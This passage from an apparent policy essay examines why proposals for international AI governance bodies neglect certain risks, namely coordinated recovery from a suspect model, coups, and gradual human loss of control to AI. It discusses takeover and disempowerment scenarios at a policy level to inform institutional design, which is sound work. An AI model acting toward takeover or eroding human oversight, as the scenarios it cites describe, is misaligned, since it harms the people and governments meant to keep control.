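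This objection leaves out the cases between a small incident and a takeover, where planning would make a difference. It also leaves out the problem of 30 countries having to recover at once. They would compete for the same engineers and replacement systems, and a government might keep using a suspect model for fear of losing ground to neighbours that kept theirs. An international body could agree in advance on the order in which countries switch off their models and who gets scarce replacements first. The Global AI Observatory's register of important systems would be a good starting point if it also recorded which services depended on which model.

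So extending the existing functions would probably be enough. The evidence for this gap is also weaker than for the others, because it consists only of omissions from the lists, and national plans or newer proposals may fill part of the gap.

### Why do the gaps recur?

Designers may be copying organisations that governments built for other dangers. Hatz cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model, and she sorts the literature on the nuclear analogy into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. None of these is about people losing influence over a society that appears to work well. Nuclear weapons have never replaced workers, so a regime for controlling them has no need to monitor who runs the economy. Nuclear inspectors also don't assess whether a country's leader might use the army against his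 own people.

Making AI easy to inspect would not close any of the four gaps, though critics in Hatz's review mostly object that it is hard to inspect. A government could inspect every data centre perfectly and still not know which decisions people should keep for themselves.

Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because better precedents were available. The Institute for Law & AI survey includes the Financial Stability Board, which looks for weaknesses that banks share. It also cites Stewart, who thinks the IAEA's advisory missions are a better model than its safeguards. In these missions, outsiders assess how well a country's regulators are prepared. Such a mission could check whether a country was ready to run its hospitals without AI. Designers who studied the IAEA could also have noticed what it leaves out, so their mistake was to copy its tasks without asking which danger they were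 meant to address.

Another possible explanation is that designers propose what states might accept. The UN advisory body did so openly when it postponed enforcement. Governments have reason to reject an agency that examines whether their own leaders might seize power, and limits on automation would slow their economic growth. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

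Political caution explains much of why the proposals don't address coups, but little of why they don't address gradual loss of control. Even designers who ignored political limits left these gaps. In the Institute for Law & AI survey, Turchin and colleagues propose a UN-backed agency that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government", and Dewey suggests an international monopoly on hazardous AI development while admitting that it may be politically impossible. Both aim to contain dangerous AI systems. As the survey describes them, neither deals with people gradually handing over their work to AI systems that seem safe, and an agency as powerful as a world government would itself be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to seize power.

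The best-supported explanation is that most designers do not say which catastrophe they want to prevent, which makes it hard to notice when a function is missing. Ho and colleagues write about "misuse and accidents", and the UN advisory body declined to make a comprehensive list of risks. In their survey, Maas and Villalobos say they did not always assess whether a type of institution would achieve its goals, and they call for research on which types would reduce the risks in practice.

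The takeover proposals support this explanation. Their designers describe the catastrophe and include prohibitions, halt orders and other functions that the general lists lack. Kulveit and colleagues, Hammond and colleagues, and Davidson and colleagues also describe their scenarios precisely and propose matching remedies, but none turns those remedies into a full design for an international body. The researchers who have thought hardest about these dangers and the people who design institutions have mostly been different groups.

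Timing partly explains this, since all three works appeared in 2025, after the inventories of 2023. But Christiano had already described a slow loss of control in 2019, and Critch had described harmful competition among automated companies in 2021. Even in the Paris declaration of November 2026, the signatories name loss of control as a risk but promise nothing about which decisions people should keep.

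Adding gradual loss of control to a list would not be enough, because nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A designer today could choose a suitable body from the matrix, but would still have to work out most of the rules the body should enforce.
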